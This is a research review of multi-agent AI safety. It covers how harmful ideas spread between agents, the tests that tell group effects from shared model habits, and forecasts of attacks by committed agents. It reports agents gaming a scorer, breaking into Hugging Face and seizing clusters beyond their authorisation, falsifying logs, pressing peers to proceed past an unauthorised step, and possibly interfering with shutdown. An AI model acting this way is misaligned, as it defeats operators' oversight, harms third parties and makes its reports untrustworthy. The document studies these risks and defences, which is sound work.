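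Groups can also have abilities that their members lack. Wijk and colleagues judge that the agents on the message board reached goals that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. Other agents looked for those whose budgets had almost run out and pressed them to volunteer too. A test of a single agent would never show this behaviour, because there would be no other agents to help.

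However, none of the three incidents clearly shows well-behaved agents misbehaving because they were in a group. Anderson concedes that the OpenAI agents probably would not have found the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. At AISI, most of the unauthorised actions came from one agent's sustained effort. The espionage campaign had human organisers who intended harm from the start. The incidents therefore support the premise more strongly as a claim about what groups can do than as a claim about what they try to do. Shen and colleagues provide better evidence about conduct. In their simulated business tasks, teams behaved less ethically than single agents, but the stakes were imaginary.

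*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) states that collusion, coordinated attacks and cascading failures "cannot be predicted by analyzing individual agents in isolation". This is too strong as a general rule, because Flint and colleagues predicted the biases of whole groups from measurements of single agents. The argument depends only on the weaker claim that the usual audits of single agents can miss dangers that arise in groups.

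### How an idea spreads from agent to agent

Epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease by its reproduction number, the average number of new cases that each case causes. The same measure works for a harmful idea or habit that agents pass on. If an agent that has adopted the idea contacts four others, and each adopts it with probability 0.3, the reproduction number is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. Ten agents with the idea then convert 12 others on average, those 12 convert about 14, and the tenth round adds about 62. If the operator removes a quarter of the contacts, each agent reaches three others and the reproduction number falls to 0.9. The tenth round then adds three or four converts, and the idea dies out after converting about 90 agents in all.

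These figures are averages. Even at 1.2, an idea that starts with a single agent dies out by chance about 60 per cent of the time. Growth also slows once many of an agent's contacts have adopted the idea.

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested how well an idea spreads among agents when it includes a call to pass it on. They used a language model to write and refine such ideas, then planted them in one agent. In a simulation of six agents working on a shared coding project, the belief that AI should dominate people took hold in groups running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 or a Qwen model, but not in groups running GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. Harmless ideas, such as a love of whales, spread more easily.

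In a second simulation, agents met in pairs and lost their conversation history after each meeting, so an idea survived only if the agent had saved it to a file. Agents passed on instructions for a particular action in 55 per cent of attempts if they had saved them in the file that defines their character, and in 17 per cent if they had saved them elsewhere. With two contacts per agent, the reproduction number would be 1.1 in the first case and 0.34 in the second. An operator could therefore make such instructions die out rather than spread by preventing agents from editing their character files.

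A simpler measure, a short warning about self-spreading ideas in the agents' instructions, worked even better. It made the agents almost completely immune, and the researchers could not refine an idea to get past it. Some warned agents persuaded the agent that approached them to delete the idea. On a simulated copy of Moltbook, ideas carried by posts alone did not spread, partly because unrelated posts diluted them. On the real site, Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts to spread such ideas, but none was very successful. They call the current risk real but limited.

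The risk could grow for two reasons. If a company has many specialised agents, an attacker may have to pass an idea through several of them to reach the one with the right permissions. Once an idea is widespread, the operator may have to simultaneously reset most of the agents that hold it, because any that remain could convert the others again.

Anderson suggests another reading of the hopeful result, that realistic spread may be hard to simulate. The ideas in these tests were artificial, and many involved doing something unrelated to the agents' work. On OpenAI's message board, agents offered one another help with problems they already had. A warning against self-spreading ideas might not make an agent suspicious of a useful tip.

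Other remedies have worked less well against gradual changes in behaviour. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) reports that ordinary agents drifted towards antisocial behaviour through interacting with each other, and that repeating their instructions often made the drift worse. Reinforcing traits the model already had reduced the drift. This method needs no access to the model's internals, so a customer could use it too.

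### A less visible route

A bias can also pass between agents without any message that mentions it. Telling a model to favour a certain number can make it more likely to name a certain animal as its favourite, for reasons nobody fully understands. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) told the first of six agents to favour such a number and let the agents talk in a chain. The agents discussed the number and did not mention the animal, but later agents still named that animal as their favourite more often.

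The effect weakened along the chain. The first agent answered "lion" about 20 times as often as after a conversation about a random number, and the last agent about twice as often. In the last agent, the effect was statistically significant for only three of the ten animals tested. A similar experiment used numbers linked to true or false answers on a quiz about common misconceptions. The average difference in accuracy was 1.0 percentage point for the first agent and 0.4 for the third.

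These effects are too small to suggest that a group could become dishonest this way, but they matter because a filter for harmful content would have nothing to block in the messages. The experiments used small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The link between number and animal differs between models, so a group of different models would probably be less affected than a group of copies.

### When agents share the cause

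Agents can also go wrong together without influencing one another. Many agents at a company may read the same code or website, and if something there leads one of them astray, it can do the same to the others. Cutting off contact between agents does not prevent this. Shared training can also make agents go wrong together. OpenAI believes that its agents learned to communicate without permission partly because it had trained them to work in teams on other tasks.

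In safety testing, many developers check whether a model secretly pursues the same bad goal everywhere. Anderson argues that evidence against such a goal would not rule out mass misbehavior. A model without such a goal can still misbehave in particular circumstances, and if thousands of copies meet those circumstances together, they may all misbehave at once.

The Hugging Face incident seems to have involved both shared causes and spread. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Being stuck was therefore a shared cause that led many agents to look for help. The attack then spread through the board. On 11 July, after one agent showed that a way in worked, the share of the board's active agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20 per cent to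 over 90 per cent within hours.

A message board also spreads ideas faster than conversations between pairs. If a post reaches 500 agents and 1 per cent of them act on it and post something similar, the reproduction number is 5. Removing a quarter of the readers lowers it only to 3.75, so to stop the spread an operator would have to close the board or make agents distrust it.

Peers also overcame some agents' doubts. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because its next step was unauthorised, then continued when another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) presents the incident as a strong case of ideas evolving as they pass between agents, including from earlier agents to later ones through old messages. It adds that the agents did not make full copies of themselves, and calls its own model of such evolution a stylised picture of a distant future.

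The main weakness of this evidence is selection bias. The 1,200 agents on the board were at most a few per cent of those OpenAI had started, and they had found the board while looking for ways to cheat. They mainly passed on a method for reaching a goal they already had. Some agents that found the board refused to take part, and some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Nobody has shown that agents with solvable tasks would have joined in if they had found the board.

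If copies of a model misbehave for the same reason, one change to their instructions may correct them all. The large improvement with ChatGPT's standard instructions and harness suggests that this can work if the operator makes the change in time.

### Whether unauthorised groups have larger aims

Anderson gives three reasons to expect unauthorised groups to be more ambitious than the agents that form them:

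- Agents with ambitious aims need more computing power, skill and access, so they have more reason to recruit others.
- If members sometimes acquire new aims, the ambitious ones give them more reason to seek influence, so those aims may spread further.
- When operators shut groups down, the most persistent and best-hidden groups survive, and Anderson expects these to be more ambitious too.

Recruitment could have this effect if ambitious agents look for partners more often than other agents do. Suppose 1 agent in 100 has an ambitious aim. If half of the ambitious agents look for partners but only 1 per cent of the others do, about a third of the agents looking for partners are ambitious. But if the others are stuck on impossible tasks and half of them look for partners too, only 1 in 100 of the agents looking for partners is ambitious.

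The second case resembles what happened at OpenAI. Agents sought one another out when they were stuck, which fits Anderson's first reason, but they had the modest aim of passing a test. Anderson therefore calls the evidence from this incident mixed. Anderson expects the effect to grow as agents become more capable, because only those with ambitious aims will still get stuck. That prediction may fail if people keep giving better agents harder tasks, since agents with ordinary aims would then get stuck as often as before.

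The group pursued its modest aim on a large scale. Within hours, agents had worked out the answers to their tasks, but they believed that an automated scorer would check how they had found the answers. One agent then assigned hundreds of others, directly or through intermediaries, to look for ways to deceive the scorer. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search. The scorer did not check how the answers were found, so the agents could have passed by submitting the ones they already had. Some agents also stopped working on their own tasks and collected credentials and access that might help the group.

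This counts as a larger aim only if the means are considered part of the aim. The agents took increasing risks, but they took them to pass the test, and the main coordinator appeared to stop pursuing Hugging Face when the attack brought it no closer to passing. An observer who saw only the break-in could easily have overestimated what the group was trying to achieve.

The experiments on spreading ideas give further reason to doubt the second mechanism. Harmful ideas spread less readily than harmless ones, and the content often became more acceptable as agents passed ideas on in their own words. In one chain, a call for AI rights weakened into a promise to take other minds seriously. An ambitious aim may motivate its holder to recruit, but it may also put off potential recruits. Anderson acknowledges that nobody knows whether ambitious aims spread more readily after adjusting for how often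 agents try to spread them.

Anderson argues that the most persistent groups survive, citing as evidence that agents soon built a new message board after OpenAI unknowingly erased an earlier one in early July. But the agents that built the new board started work after the old one was gone, so the same conditions seem to have produced a second group, rather than one group surviving the erasure. Training might still favour such behaviour over time, since OpenAI found that unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

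The premise about larger aims is therefore the weakest of the four, but a group can do serious damage with a small aim. On 4 July, before the attack on Hugging Face, agents sent so many requests to OpenAI's internal service that it stopped working, although nothing suggests that any of them was trying to disable it.

### Whether people could respond in time

In both test incidents, people took much longer to notice the problem than to act on it. An agent found working credentials for Hugging Face on the morning of 10 July, and by 12 July agents had administrator-level access to several of the company's computer clusters. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, the same day agents gained full control of one of its research clusters. At AISI, the unauthorised activity began on 25 July. An alert came on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour.

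Much of the delay came from choices that an operator can reverse. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It now expects staff to pause an activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It is uncertain whether faster agents would leave that much time.

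Agents could also make a response harder by falsifying the evidence. In about 7 per cent of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents had falsified the log of what they had done. The cases the investigators found were small trials, apparently meant to fool the scorer rather than people. But the records were so long that the investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse them, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

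Breaking into computers is still far from causing a catastrophe. The agents obtained some private data from Hugging Face, but OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products, and AISI has found no resulting harm in the real world. To cause deaths on a large scale or take lasting power, a group of agents would need to control something that people depend on, and keep control while those people tried to take it back.

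The OpenAI agents also depended on someone else's computers. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably ended their runs. Activity on the board then fell sharply, a day before Hugging Face shut the remaining agents out. If that explanation is right, an ordinary interruption did more to stop the group than any deliberate response had up to then.

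That protection lasts only as long as the group cannot run elsewhere or take over the machines it runs on. By 19 July, agents controlled the research cluster that supported the virtual machines in which OpenAI's agents carry out their actions. A group with such access might be able to interfere with its own shutdown. Whether these agents would have done so is unknown, because the independent investigation covered events only up to 13 July and did not examine whether they would have done worse in other circumstances.

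## Telling a group effect from a habit of the model

When many agents do the same thing, they may have influenced one another, as agents did on OpenAI's message board when they joined the attack on Hugging Face. They may also share a habit from training, or their set-up may push them all towards the same choice. The outcome can look the same in each case, but the remedies differ. Limiting contact between agents helps only if they are influencing one another. Changing a shared habit takes a different model or different instructions, and the operator has to correct a faulty set-up.

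### How a set-up can imitate agreement

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran the naming game with 24 agents and a list of ten names. With six of the twelve models, the agents reached agreement after 50 interactions, the earliest point at which the software could detect it. Full records for five of these models showed that the agents had matched in each of the first 20 interactions, always on the first name in the list. Bin Tareaf first concluded that the agents were recalling an answer from training and had not negotiated.

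However, every agent had seen the list in the same order, and the software replaced any unreadable reply with the first name. Bin Tareaf shuffled the list separately for each agent and replaced unreadable replies with random names. The five models still settled on the same name, but they needed 75 to 129 interactions. The agents did share a preference for a particular name, but the fixed order had hidden a short negotiation. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B, reached agreement in only two of three runs with shuffled lists and took at least 14 times as long.

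Changing the payoffs of a game can expose a habit from training. In the usual repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player gains by betraying the other in the last round, when the other can no longer retaliate. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperating was always the better choice. Qwen3-32B agents then cooperated throughout the first nine rounds but still betrayed their partners in 32 per cent of final rounds, probably because they were following a pattern learned from the usual game.

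### A pattern that random choices also produce

Before attributing a pattern to agents' behaviour, a researcher can check whether random choices produce it too. Itkin applied this check to EconAgent, a simulated economy in which each household is a language-model agent that decides every month whether to work and how much to spend. The EconAgent paper had reported two patterns known from real economies. Output fell as unemployment rose (Okun's law, with a correlation of −0.918), and inflation also fell as unemployment rose (the Phillips curve, with a correlation of −0.619).

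When Itkin had households decide whether to work by simulated coin flip, the correlation for Okun's law was −0.998, stronger than with language models. The simulation calculates output almost entirely from the number of households that work. If each of 100 households can produce one unit, 52 workers produce 52 units and leave 48 households unemployed, whatever their reasons for working. Okun's law therefore failed the check, because its appearance in EconAgent is not evidence about the agents.

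The Phillips curve passed the test because nothing in the software links employment directly to wages. Of the three mechanisms Itkin tried, only making households more willing to work when prices were rising could produce a correlation as strong as the reported one.

The same check applies to simpler claims. Finding that every group of five agents reaches a majority between two options is not evidence of a group effect, because five coin flips always produce a majority too.

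### Starting groups from random opinions

A coin flip has no built-in answer, so this check cannot detect one. Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, tests for a built-in answer by starting groups from random opinions on a scale from 0 to 100 and comparing where they start with where they finish. If a group's average opinion is m₀ at the start, the model's built-in answer is p, and κ is the weight of that answer, the final average is

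(1 − κ)m₀ + κp

The test uses two numbers, the slope and the bias. The slope, 1 − κ, is how much the final average rises when the starting average rises by one point. The bias, κ(p − m₀), is the final average minus the starting average. The table shows three groups, with a built-in answer of 10.

| Starting average | Final average, no built-in answer (κ = 0) | Final average, mixed (κ = 0.5) | Final average, built-in answer only (κ = 1) |
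|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| 50 | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| 80 | 80 | 45 | 10 |
| **Slope** | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Average bias** | 0 | −20 | −40 |

The average bias and the slope are both needed. If the built-in answer were 50, the average bias would be 0 in every column, and only the slope would reveal it.

A weak pull towards the built-in answer can have a large effect in a group. Suppose that in each round an agent gives 80 per cent of the weight to its peers' opinions, 10 per cent to its own starting opinion and 10 per cent to the built-in answer. If all agents have equal influence, listening to peers doesn't change the group's average opinion. The final average depends only on the other two weights, and because these are equal, it settles halfway between the average starting opinion and the built-in answer. Yang found that Claude and GPT-5.5 instead start each round from their latest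 opinion. In that case, even a weak pull eventually moves the group all the way to the built-in answer. A pull of 10 per cent per round moves it more than halfway in seven rounds.

### What happened to a reported consensus

*Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (Chuang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reported that agents have a strong inherent bias towards accurate information, which leads groups to agree with the scientific view. Yang ran the random-start test on six claims with newer models. On remote work, social media, nuclear power and genetically modified food, the average bias was at most 1.5 points, so the groups were just averaging their starting opinions.

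On settled facts, the result depended on the model. When groups discussed whether the Earth is flat, average agreement fell by 46 points with Claude and GPT-5.5, 18 points with DeepSeek and only 0.2 points with Gemini. On whether vaccines are harmful, it fell by 28, 27, 6.5 and 0.4 points respectively. Yang concludes that Chuang and colleagues had combined ordinary averaging with a built-in answer that only some models have. Chuang and colleagues also attributed the consensus to a bias in the agents, so the disagreement is narrower than it sounds. Yang's results show that not all models have this bias, but they come from newer models and cannot show what happened in the original groups.

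The flat-Earth answer is also at the end of the scale, which could distort the result because opinions cannot go below 0. Yang therefore repeated the test with facts whose answers are away from the ends, such as the percentage of the Earth's surface covered by water (71). Qwen groups ended near 71 whether they started at 15 or at 90, so the limits of the scale cannot explain the pull. DeepSeek and Gemini groups stayed near their starting averages, although their agents gave about 71 when asked alone.

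Chuang and colleagues also found that opinions fragmented when prompts gave agents a confirmation bias. Yang found a similar effect in groups containing two communities with opposing views. Discussion narrowed the gap between the communities by about half or more with ordinary prompts, but did not narrow it with confirmation-bias prompts. A researcher who saw only the confirmation-bias result could mistake an effect of the prompt for a tendency of the agents to polarise.

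### Why the test needs agents without peers

The small upward drifts that Dhayalkar measured can also produce a slope near zero, so such a slope does not prove that a model has a fixed answer. Suppose belief rises by 0.01 per exchange on a scale from 0 to 1. After 20 exchanges, groups that started at 0.3 and 0.7 are at 0.5 and 0.9, so the slope is still 1 and the bias is 0.2. Once both groups reach 1, the slope is 0. Running the test for different lengths of time can reveal such a drift.

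Models sometimes change their stated belief when asked again without any message from a peer, so drift can come from the agents alone. Dhayalkar measured this drift separately. Llama 3.1 agents moved outside the range between their own opinion and their peer's in 41.4 per cent of exchanges, which looks like an extreme reaction to the peer. The figure fell to 3.7 per cent after excluding moves in the direction the model drifted without a peer's message.

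Another control is to hide earlier opinions from the agents. *Spiral of Silence in Large Language Model Agents* (2025) gave agents a record of earlier opinions, a persona, both or neither. A majority opinion came to dominate when agents had both. With personas alone, opinions stayed varied and uncorrelated, so the majority's dominance depended on agents seeing what others had said.

### Influence between two agents can mislead

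Yang changed a peer's stated opinion and recorded how far an agent moved, a measure of influence that might be expected to predict how a group behaves. When the peer's opinion rose by 10 points, a DeepSeek agent moved by 4.3 points and a Claude agent by 1.5. Agents responded about as strongly to a number that did not come from a peer, so this measures how they respond to evidence in general rather than to peers in particular.

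By this measure, DeepSeek groups should have agreed most readily and Claude groups least. But in groups of six that exchanged written arguments, opinions ended an average of 3 to 5 points apart with Claude and GPT-5.5, and 59 to 76 points apart with DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen. The message format does not fully explain this, because a single written argument still moved DeepSeek agents by 27 per cent of the change in the peer's position, while a whole group's written arguments moved them by about 1 per cent.

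Under any rule that adds up or averages peers' influence, five peers who agree must influence an agent at least as much as one does. DeepSeek's response does not fit such a rule. Yang then measured how far a group's written arguments moved each model. This predicted the outcome much better, with a correlation of −0.70 with the distance left between opinions across 16 models. Mixtral was a clear exception, since a group could easily move its agents but they did not reach agreement. A measurement on one agent can therefore help predict a group's behavior, but the test should give the agent the same input it would see in the group.

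### When a formula can stand in for the agents

Telling a group effect from a habit of the model takes many runs, which are expensive with live models. Itkin therefore replaces each agent with a formula of two to twelve parameters, fitted to a few hundred or a few thousand of the model's real decisions. Three thousand decisions from DeepSeek cost 44 US cents. With the formulas, a researcher can switch off one part of the agents' behaviour at a time and check whether the group's pattern persists.

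Whether the formula works depends mainly on what the agents see. If they all react to the same population average, its errors come from chance differences between agents and shrink in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of agents, so quadrupling the number of agents halves the error. If each community has its own news feed, a misleading feed shifts all its readers in the same direction, so adding communities reduces the error but adding readers does not. If agents see only their neighbours, the error depends on the network and can grow with the population.

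Smallville, a simulated town of 25 agents, illustrates the last case. Its developers reported that an invitation to a party reached 13 agents by word of mouth. In Itkin's version, the invitation reached 11.4 agents on average when each agent knew about six others, but all 25 when anyone could talk to anyone. The match with the original is loose, because the number of acquaintances was a guess and the invitation reached from 7 to 19 agents under other guesses.

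Even without networks, a prediction based on the average signal can be wrong when agents respond unevenly. Suppose every agent works if a price signal is 10 or more, and the probability of working falls by 10 percentage points for each point below that. If half the agents misread a signal of 10 as 8 and the other half as 12, the first half work 80 per cent of the time and the second half always work. The average signal is still 10, which gives a prediction of 100 per cent, but the average rate of work is 90 per cent. Adding agents does not reduce this error. Itkin found such a limit in DeepSeek's decisions about work, where the error stayed at 0.018 as the number of agents rose from 100 to 3,200, while the error for spending kept falling.

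A small live group can show whether a formula is good enough. Dhayalkar ran groups of 12 real agents for eight rounds and gave the fitted formula the same encounters. For all eight models, the formula predicted each next step better than simple averaging did. In one group, averaging predicted that the Qwen2.5-3B agents would become more convinced of a false claim, but they became less convinced.

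### Measuring the discussion

All these tests compare outcomes, but the course of a discussion can also contain evidence of what caused them. Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, measure how evenly influence is spread. Each time an agent moves closer to a peer's previous position, that peer gets credit, weighted by how well the agent justified the move. If pₐ is agent a's share of all the credit among A agents, influence asymmetry is

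1 + (Σ pₐ log pₐ) / log A

The first measure is 0 if all agents have equal shares of the credit and 1 if one agent has all of it. With three agents and shares of two-thirds, one-sixth and one-sixth, it is 0.21. A second measure, responsiveness, is how often agents move towards the average of their peers' previous positions, again weighted by their reasoning.

To check the measures, Pitre and colleagues told agents to misbehave in specific ways. A domineering agent mainly affected the asymmetry score, and agents that ignored one another mainly affected responsiveness. People who compared pairs of debates preferred the one with better process scores 70 to 75 per cent of the time. Whether a debate reached consensus predicted their choice little better than chance. On questions where most agents were wrong at first, debates with high process scores reached the right answer 74 per cent of the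 time, and those with low scores 40 per cent. Better discussion may have caused the difference, but easier questions could also have led to both better discussion and more corrections.

Responsiveness alone cannot distinguish influence between agents from a habit they share. Suppose two agents start at −2 and 2 on a five-point scale and both drift to a default answer of 0. Each has moved closer to the other's earlier position, so both count as responsive even if neither read the other's message. The measure needs a comparison with agents that answer again without seeing their peers' messages.

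### Riedl's test for coordination

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tests for coordination among agents that exchange no messages. Ten agents each choose a number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. Agents that all behave alike can keep missing the target. If the target is 47 and all ten choose 5, the total is 50, and if they all switch to 4, it is 40. They would reach 47 if three switched to 4 while the other seven stayed at 5.

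The test uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. When two agents always make the same choice, their information is redundant, because either choice reveals the other. Information is synergistic if only the agents together provide it. Suppose two agents each choose high or low at random and succeed only if their choices differ. Neither choice alone helps predict success, but the two together determine it. Riedl and Rosas (2026) explain in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that perfectly synchronised or cloned parts can supply only redundant information. A habit that makes every agent act identically therefore produces no synergy.

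One of Riedl's scores is

I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

Here I is mutual information, Vₜ is the group's error in round t, and Xₖ,ₜ is agent k's choice in that round. A positive score means that the group's current error gives more information about its next error than the agents' choices do when each is measured separately and the amounts are added. The score subtracts redundant information once for every agent that supplies it, so it can be negative even when some synergy exists.

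Riedl compares the real records with two kinds of shuffled records. The first kind mixes up which agent made each choice, removing any stable roles. The second shifts each agent's record in time, which keeps the agent's own habits but stops them lining up with the other agents' choices. If the agents coordinate, the real records should score higher than the shuffled ones.

Across 600 groups of GPT-4.1 agents, the combined evidence for synergy was strong. But only about 3.5 per cent of the groups passed a 5 per cent significance test individually, which is no more than chance would produce, so an operator cannot yet use this score to tell whether a particular group is coordinating. Giving agents personas made their roles more distinct. When agents with personas were also asked to think about what others might do, the group's behaviour became more predictable. Neither change significantly affected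 how often groups succeeded. Synergy improved performance only in combination with redundancy, which Riedl interprets as a shared aim. The results come from one guessing game, and synergy would be harder to measure in longer, less structured work.

### Whether the cause matters for safety

A shared habit can do as much harm as a group effect, so an operator facing an incident should stop the agents before investigating why they acted alike. The cause matters when the operator decides what to change before restarting them. For example, erasing OpenAI's first message board did not stop other stuck agents from building a new one.

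Suppose 60 of 100 agents take a forbidden shortcut when they work alone, and 90 do so when they can read one another's messages. Separating the agents would prevent only 30 of those 90 cases. To find a better remedy, the operator could test new instructions both on separated agents and on connected ones. The model's habit and the group's influence can also reinforce each other. Okawa predicts that a group's bias emerges suddenly once conformity passes a threshold, which depends on the models' initial bias and the randomness of their output. Weakening a slight habit could then prevent a much larger group effect.

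In Dhayalkar's groups of real agents, changing who could talk to whom moved the final belief in false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82. In the naming game, however, a different network reversed GPT groups' choice between "tall" and "short". Assigning different roles to copies of one model may not overcome the model's biases. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) cites earlier work in which agents told to argue for a perspective drifted back towards those biases.

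The remedy also depends on how the agents work together. Riedl and Rosas note that losing a single member can disrupt synergy but not redundancy. Removing one agent might therefore break up a coordinated group but would barely affect a hundred agents with the same habit.

For safety, a model's built-in answer can be preferable to averaging. Yang calls averaging "real" and a built-in answer an "artifact", which makes sense for a researcher studying social influence. But if an attacker planted the belief that the Earth is flat in most members of a group, Yang's results suggest that Claude agents would return to the right answer, while Gemini agents would average the false belief into their conclusion.

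## Measurements that forecast how a population will respond

An operator may know why agents act alike but not what they will do when conditions change, for example when an attacker takes over some of them. A measurement helps only if it gives a forecast before the failure, predicts better than auditing agents individually, and helps someone decide what to do. Such decisions usually require more than knowing that a group is vulnerable. For example, an operator who knows that four compromised agents out of twelve would raise the share of closed security alerts from 54 to 65 per cent can work out how many agents can safely share a login or data source.

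### A forecast from normal operation

Magistrali and Shani (2026) made forecasts of this kind in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* for twelve Llama 3.1 8B agents that sort security alerts. As in the naming game, the agents are paired at random, are rewarded for matching and have a five-encounter memory, but here each agent either escalates the alert to a person or dismisses it. An attack replaces some of the twelve with committed agents that always dismiss the alert.

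Two nearly identical alerts described a data transfer that looked like a routine backup, but the first was missing a minor log line, while in the second the line had arrived late and matched the records. An agent deciding alone dismissed the first alert with probability 0.39 and the second with probability 0.34. In groups without attackers, the rates were 0.26 and 0.54. Testing agents individually would have suggested that the two alerts were about equally likely to be dismissed, with the first slightly more likely, but groups dismissed the second about twice as often.

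To forecast the group's behaviour, Magistrali and Shani took a response curve from twelve runs without attackers, about 4,300 decisions in all. They sorted the decisions by *d*, the number of dismissals among the agent's last five partners, and averaged the probability of dismissing at each count. For the alert with the missing log line, the curve *g*(*d*) was:

| Dismissals remembered (*d*) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
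|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of dismissing, *g*(*d*) | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

If the agents currently dismiss this alert 40 per cent of the time, averaging the curve over the memories they would then have gives a new rate of 29 per cent. Repeating the calculation gives 26 per cent, and with further repetition the rate settles between 24 and 25 per cent. This is close to the groups' measured rate of 26 per cent.

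The same calculation works for an attack. If *p* is the rate at which honest agents dismiss and *k* of the twelve agents are committed, a remembered partner dismissed with probability

φ = (k + (12 − k)p) / 12

The forecast is the value of *p* that reproduces itself:

p = Σ C(5, d) φ^d (1 − φ)^(5−d) g(d)

The sum runs from d = 0 to 5, and C(5, d) is the number of ways to place *d* dismissals in five memory slots. The equation assumes that the five memories are independent and that an attack changes what agents see but not how they respond to it.

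Magistrali and Shani recorded forecasts for the second alert before running three attacks:

| Committed agents | Forecast *p* | Measured *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.599 | 0.606 |
| 4 | 0.654 | 0.658 |
| 5 | 0.680 | 0.685 |

With five committed agents, an honest agent sees a dismissal in about 81 per cent of its encounters. Some of these dismissals come from the committed agents, and the rest come from honest agents responding to the attack.

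The forecasts had an average error of 0.006. The pass mark of 0.05 was lenient, since a constant prediction of 0.65 would also have passed. Comparisons with other methods are more informative. The average error was 0.110 when assuming that an attack changes nothing, 0.017 with a straight-line response curve, and 0.018 when drawing lines between the results of earlier attacks with one, three and six committed agents. Magistrali and Shani had used those earlier attacks to help choose the type of model, but the response curve included no decisions made under attack.

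Another method, which estimated the curve by giving a single agent invented histories, put the normal dismissal rate for the second alert 0.18 too high. The improvement therefore came from observing the agents together, which the operator could do without attacking the group.

### Where the forecast goes wrong

The same curve also gave forecasts for groups of 24 and 48 agents. With half the agents committed, the forecast for 24 agents was 0.710 and the measured rate was 0.681. For 48 agents, the forecast was 0.707 and the measured rate was 0.674. The measured rates for all ten combinations of group size and attack strength were within 0.05 of their forecasts, but every forecast was too high. In eight of the twelve tests, which included two repeats, the measured rate fell below the narrower range expected from chance variation around the forecast.

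On the alert with the missing log line, the forecast underestimated the effect of the attack, which is a more dangerous mistake than overestimating it. With six committed agents, the equation gives a dismissal rate of about 0.48, but honest agents dismissed at a rate of 0.60 by the end of a 30-round attack. One likely reason is that the attack created situations that had rarely occurred in normal operation. At the forecast rate, about two-thirds of memories would contain four or five dismissals, but the response curve for those counts was estimated from only 108 decisions.

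Counting dismissals also leaves out what the committed agents say. In another test, a written rule required agents to escalate an alert with a missing record. Without attackers, groups dismissed the alert 1.1 per cent of the time, and adding six silent committed agents did not noticeably change this. When the committed agents gave a persuasive reason for every dismissal, the rate rose to 4.9 per cent. The forecast still met the pass mark, a tolerance of five percentage points, although violations had more than quadrupled. That tolerance is far too wide for rare but serious errors.

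A group can also cross a dangerous threshold repeatedly while its average stays below it. Magistrali and Shani count a group as captured when at least three-quarters of its honest agents have most recently dismissed the alert at the end of three rounds in a row. With six committed agents, honest agents dismissed the second alert 69 per cent of the time on average, yet all eight groups were captured within 60 rounds. If six honest agents each dismiss independently with probability 0.69, at least five do so in 40 per cent of rounds. Any three consecutive rounds then have about a 6 per cent chance of all meeting the threshold, so a group that runs long enough will eventually be captured. One of eight groups without attackers also met the definition.

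The forecast also depends on how many peers each agent can see. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, simulated social networks of 1,000 Mistral 7B agents. Each agent learned how many of the accounts it followed had shared a political post, then decided whether to share it too. Agents shared a post at most 1 per cent of the time when 2 of 10 accounts had shared it, but between 20 and 94 per cent of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had. A response curve based only on the fraction of peers would give the same forecast for both cases.

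A forecast from a curve averaged over different numbers of contacts can miss a large cascade. On a network where agents had two contacts on average, a post supporting gun ownership spread from about 1.6 per cent of agents to 73 per cent, and such a forecast missed it. Agents with three contacts, one of whom had shared the post, shared it 82 per cent of the time, but the averaged curve gave a rate of 45 per cent.

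Separate curves for each number of contacts predicted the live groups well, except that two posts spread slightly earlier than forecast. The calculation has to allow for repeated requests, because an agent that shares with probability 0.2 each time another contact shares has a 49 per cent chance (1 − 0.8³) of having shared after three requests. Measuring the curves took about two million queries per post. Magistrali and Shani needed far fewer decisions because every agent remembered the same number of encounters and could meet any other agent.

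Forecasts can also work when agents exchange written arguments. El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, simulated 9,600 groups that discussed mathematics problems or political statements for eight rounds. They fitted a model of each agent's leaning and the influence of its peers. The model predicted discussions of new questions from opening opinions alone, and did so better than standard methods. It also worked on kinds of network absent from the fitting data. The opening majority sometimes weakened or reversed, so a count of opening votes would not have been enough to predict the outcome. The experiments studied ordinary discussion and did not test whether the model can forecast an attack.

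### Showing agents one another's reasons

A response curve can also help an operator compare defences. One possible defence is to show agents their honest peers' reasons as well as their choices, so that they don't read only a committed agent's argument. Magistrali and Shani tested this on the alert with the missing log line, with three committed agents. The attack raised dismissals by 21 percentage points when honest agents' reasons were hidden, but dismissals fell by 2 points when agents could see those reasons.

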